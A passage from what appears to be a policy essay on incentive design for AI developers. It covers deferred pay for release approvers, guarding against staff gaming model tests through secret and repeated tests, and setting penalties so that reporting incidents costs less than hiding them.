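A developer that holds back stock may lose researchers to a rival that does not. An employee who values money 10 percent less for each year she waits would need $2.42 million in two years to replace $2 million now, so the developer would have to pay her about $420,000 more to make up for the delay. Doing this for 5,000 employees would cost $2.1 billion, but doing it for the 50 people who certify tests and approve releases would cost $21 million, which a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford.

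Competition for staff may even help the plan work. In the model by Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, moderate deferral of pay helps most reliably when managers have good offers elsewhere. But the model does not cover employees who leave because they distrust the people who would judge them. Those employees would care more about a fair hearing before outside directors than about extra stock. Developers also cannot just agree with each other to impose the same hold-back, because agreements between employers about pay can break antitrust law.

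Another objection is that staff will game the tests. If a bonus depends on passing them, a team may choose easy tests or train the model on the questions. The developer should therefore pay people for running the tests properly and reporting the results accurately, whatever the results are. The release panel could also keep some tests secret from the product team. Repeating a random sample of tests is more likely to expose widespread cheating than a single false result. If the panel repeats 3 of 20 tests, it has a 15 percent chance of catching one false result and a 40 percent chance of catching at least one of three.

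Secret tests can leave a team unaware of weaknesses it needs to fix, and the panel may choose tests that have little to do with real risks. The panel could reveal each secret test after a release and replace it with a new one, so that the team could learn from the results.

Penalties can also lead employees to hide incidents. Suppose someone who reports her own mistake loses $50,000, while someone who hides one loses $500,000 if the company finds out. With a 20 percent chance of discovery, hiding the mistake costs $100,000 on average, so reporting it is cheaper. If the penalty for a reported mistake rose to $150,000, hiding it would be cheaper on average.

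The penalty for an honest report must therefore be well below the average cost of hiding the problem, and for most honest mistakes it should probably be zero. The SI guidance supports this. As Smalley reported, early detection that leads to prompt repairs and self-reporting can count strongly in a company's favor. A developer that reports many small problems may have a better compliance program than one that reports none.

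This reply works only if the company has a realistic chance of finding what people hide. If a team can delete the logs of its AI agents, the chance of discovery might fall from 20 percent to 5 percent. Hiding the mistake would then cost $25,000 on average, half the penalty for reporting it. People outside the product team, whose pay does not depend on the release, should keep the logs.
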